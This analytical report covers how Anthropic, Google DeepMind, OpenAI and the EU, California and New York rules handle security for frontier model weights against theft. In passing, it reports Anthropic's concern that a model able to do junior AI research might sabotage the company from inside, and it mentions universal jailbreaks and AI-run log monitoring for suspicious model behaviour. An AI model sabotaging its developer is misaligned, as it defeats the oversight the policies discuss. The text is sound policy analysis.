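In 2023, Anthropic promised to have ASL-3 security in place before it trained an ASL-3 model, and to pause training if its ability to train models outpaced its security. It also promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. Anthropic expected these rules to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two.

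The trigger was a test of current capability, widened by the 1% rule and the 6x buffer. Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results itself.

### The 2024 rewrite

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both of those numbers with a general requirement to match the effort that likely attackers would make. It explained that specific methods can become outdated, and that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to say exactly how large a buffer should be. It also admitted that it hadn't explicitly designed its tests in one field to establish the 6x buffer, and had relied on rough predictions instead.

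The new trigger was more forward-looking, because it allowed for unsurprising advances in elicitation and included some margin for theft. The May 2025 version of the policy also required Anthropic to forecast, at each full assessment, how much widely available elicitation methods might improve and how the model would score in the next round of tests. If a model was just below a threshold, the executive responsible for the policy could limit further training until ASL-3 measures were ready.

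This is the closest Anthropic has come to adopting the forecast rule. But Anthropic didn't specify the size of the headroom, and the forecasts were informal. It hoped to eventually make them reliable enough for risk judgments.

Anthropic's 2023 policy required ASL-3 security for a model that showed early signs of copying itself without human help. The 2024 rewrite required only more testing and faster preparation, because the company no longer thought this ability was dangerous enough at that level to need ASL-3.

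Anthropic specified more precisely which attackers ASL-3 security should stop. It included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, its own employees and state programmes that attack many targets with standard techniques. It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically and about ten other groups with state-level resources, on the grounds that further tests should confirm that the model wouldn't make these attackers meaningfully more harmful. Testing the current model can't confirm this for a state that keeps a stolen copy for years and improves it.

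If Anthropic couldn't meet the standard immediately, it could take temporary measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If those measures weren't good enough, it would delete the weights. It also promised not to train an equally capable model until the security was ready.

These decisions rested mainly with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* argues that strong outside auditing would have been a more ambitious check. It also quotes a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

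### Which insiders count

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its promise to protect its models from theft by its own employees. The promise had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new version excluded anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. About a week later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

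Anthropic gave a separate reason for each danger. A model that helps amateurs make weapons is most dangerous if many people can use it without safeguards. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards on many kinds of request, was more likely than theft to cause this. It also thought few employees could steal the model, so they added little to the risk. For a model that can do the work of a junior AI researcher, Anthropic worried mainly that it might sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

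Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic hadn't explained what "systems that process model weights" meant. If the phrase covered everyone who could work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, Anthropic might have excluded a large share of its technical staff. This would also weaken protection against outsiders, because hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account. Greenblatt added that a model stolen for its commercial value could spread widely and become more dangerous as elicitation improved.

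That last point is a good answer to Anthropic's comparison with jailbreaks. A leaked model also gives many people access without safeguards, and the developer can't end that access by fixing a filter. Anthropic's argument is stronger if a thief would keep the model private. Greenblatt argued that a less careful rival could use a stolen model to speed up its AI research, a danger Anthropic left out of its reasoning about sabotage.

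Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had changed the rule because it couldn't meet the old one. He acknowledged that the company might have complied throughout, for example by using temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it had, which is a weakness of any security promise that only the company checks.

### Whether a cloud company's staff are insiders

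In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to protect its model weights against corporate espionage teams. It runs its models partly in other companies' data centres, including those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that this broke the policy. A senior executive at any of these companies could give an espionage team physical access to the machines, and Habryka thought a competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

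He thought such a theft was unlikely. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. He thought Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver, but didn't consider its choice especially reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but that he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May change, which excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the policy covered, addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, agreed that the threat was outside the policy. He thought "insider" could naturally include people at a partner company with authorised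 access, and said the main worry at this level of capability was individuals or small groups of terrorists.

Clinton's two answers are compatible, because Anthropic could apply the same protections everywhere without claiming that they would stop an executive at the company that owns the machines. But most readers would probably not guess that a promise about Anthropic's "internal employees" exempted executives at Amazon. Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision.

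The definition could make a large practical difference. Habryka estimated that the broad reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing a model in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is under 1% with 75 such people and about 22% with 2,500.

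### Version 3 and the end of the unilateral promise

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy was to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a plan for itself and a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could become less safe.

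Anthropic's security recommendations for the industry differ greatly from its own plans. For models that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, it recommends roughly SL4 security across the industry, but promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for its own models. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends the same level for the industry, but its own plan is to fund ambitious research into stronger security. Its May 2025 policy would have required security against states at a similar threshold.

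Anthropic's recommendation of "roughly SL4" for automated AI research may turn out to be too low by its own standard. Anthropic says a developer should make a strong argument that theft won't help even users backed by the most capable states to cause a catastrophe, and that security should match the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. A model that can automate AI research seems likely to be a top priority for the most capable states, which would call for SL5.

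One of the new triggers does allow for a forecast. Anthropic will treat the AI research threshold as crossed if it sees or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly helped cause. If progress was previously equivalent to a ninefold increase in effective compute each year, a doubled pace would be equivalent to about an 81-fold increase. But the forecast covers the pace of the whole field, not how much later methods could add to a particular set of stolen weights.

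Version 3.1, from April 2026, has no equivalent to the earlier headroom for theft, although Anthropic still recommends that developers consider harm from "stolen or modified model weights". A developer could include later improvements when considering this harm, but nothing requires it to choose a period and show that a stolen copy would stay safe for that long.

In exchange, Anthropic publishes more, including a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. By April 2026, it had met its goal of launching the security research projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, which could catch some of the insiders it excluded in 2025.

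The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer still make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, must also approve a risk report if the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make its contribution to the risk small. Anthropic must seek an outside review if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and leaves out important information, and the trust can request a review in other cases. About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its security is good enough.

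Anthropic will still delay development if it has, or is about to have, a model past the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The level of security can therefore depend on a forecast of competitors' progress, though it doesn't depend on a forecast of what a stolen copy could become.

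### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the other developers

Google DeepMind and OpenAI also base their security requirements mainly on what a model can do now. The table compares the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with Anthropic's latest policy.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
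|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers stronger security | Thresholds for weapons and AI research | "Critical capability levels" in several fields | "High" and "Critical" capability |
| Present or forecast capability | Present, except for expected acceleration of AI progress | Present, with early-warning tests | Present |
| Attackers in scope | Depends on the threshold, from small groups to states | Those covered by RAND's SL2 to SL4 | Not sorted into RAND's classes |
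| Who checks | Executives, with outside review in some cases | Internal review bodies | An internal advisory group, with oversight by a board committee |

Google DeepMind recommends a RAND security level for each of these capability thresholds: SL2 for a model that gives significant help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for one that greatly accelerates AI research and SL4 for one that can automate it. The higher levels suit models that accelerate or automate AI research, because states have a strong reason to steal them. But SL2 seems low for weapons, because RAND doesn't expect it to stop a criminal syndicate, which could sell the model to people who want a weapon. Google DeepMind's early-warning tests are meant to leave some time before a model reaches a threshold, but that helps only if the company can reach the next security level in that time.

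OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development too. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023, but OpenAI's applies only at the highest level of danger.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers and lists protection of model weights as a common element, but the promises vary in strength. Meta's 2025 framework, for example, called for protecting its most dangerous models against hacking and theft as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". A company could meet that standard with weak security if strong security would cost too much.

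### Astra and the "cannot rule out" trigger

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical capability in cybersecurity, the highest level in its 2025 framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, and on 1 September it classified the model as Critical.

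OpenAI was right not to wait for certainty. When tests are ambiguous, a developer that acts only on proof can leave a dangerous model badly protected while it gathers more evidence. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, the burden is to show that the model isn't dangerous, so uncertainty leads to more security. Anthropic had used the same reasoning for Claude Opus 4.

But this trigger only partly substitutes for a forecast, mainly because it usually applies to the model as it is now. Suppose a developer can show that its model is at least 2x below a danger threshold, and therefore not dangerous today. If later methods improve the model 4x a year, a stolen copy could still cross the threshold in six months. In the earlier example, where the frontier grows 15x a year and open models are four months behind, the stolen copy would cross about a month before an open model did.

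The trigger also comes late. OpenAI acted 25 days before it classified Astra as Critical, while RAND hopes developers can build SL3 in six to twelve months. OpenAI may have begun preparing earlier, but a developer that hadn't could do little in 25 days beyond restricting access and stopping work. Such a pause reduces the number of people and systems that can reach the weights, but a thief could still steal them.

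"Cannot rule out" also lacks a stated probability. One developer might act on a 2% chance that a model is dangerous and another might wait for 30%, and both could use the same phrase. As tests become less informative, a cautious developer would apply the trigger to nearly every model and so face pressure to relax its interpretation. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like.

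A developer could fix much of this by asking whether someone who stole the model today could make it dangerous within a year, and by stating in advance the highest probability of that it would accept.

### The European code of practice

According to GovAI, policies like these served as a foundation for laws in the European Union, California and New York. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so the basic duty depends on training compute, regardless of the model's results on tests for danger.

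The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter must state which attackers its security should stop, including at least outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders and any other attackers it expects. It must consider its models' current and expected capabilities, and may introduce security measures in stages as the models become more capable.

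The code also covers much of what the forecast rule needs. Developers estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any existing model, which could help them start slow security projects in time. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for tests that missed something and for improvements in capability after the assessment. The code doesn't set the size of the margin or the number of months of improvement it must cover. The Commission's AI Office can question a developer's choices but has no agreed figure to compare them with.

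The code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is a simple version of the marginal-harm argument, and it counts only open models that already exist. But the exemption compares models' general capabilities, so it could cover a closed model that is more dangerous in biology than any open one.

### California and New York

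California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by "internal or external parties". Under the law, each company decides how capable an attacker its security must stop.

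The company also chooses its own capability thresholds and can base them on present capability alone. If it significantly changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic voluntarily explained the change it made in May 2025. A similar change would require a public explanation, but not outside approval.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's approach, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident rather than California's 15 days. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

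| Law | Applies from | Maximum penalty | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million for each violation | California's attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | New York's attorney general |

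The American fines are small compared with the cost of strong security. In the earlier invented example, moving from SL3 to SL4 cost $50 million a month, so a $1 million fine would hardly affect the decision. A European fine could be much larger, up to $600 million for a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, which is as much as a year of SL4 cost in that example.

### Allowance for improvement after a theft

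None of the three laws explicitly requires a developer to estimate how much a thief could later improve a stolen model and to set security accordingly. The European code comes closest, because its safety margin has to cover later improvements in capability. A regulator could reasonably read that to include a thief's improvements, but a developer could argue that the margin covers only changes to copies the developer controls. California and New York leave the question to each company, which could satisfy either law with a framework based on present capability.

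The rules also differ on what a company must report after a theft. Under the European code, a developer has to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it. In California, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A company could therefore discover the theft of a model it considered harmless and have no duty under that part of the law to tell the state. If new methods made the stolen copy dangerous a year later, the authorities might not know it existed until someone used it.
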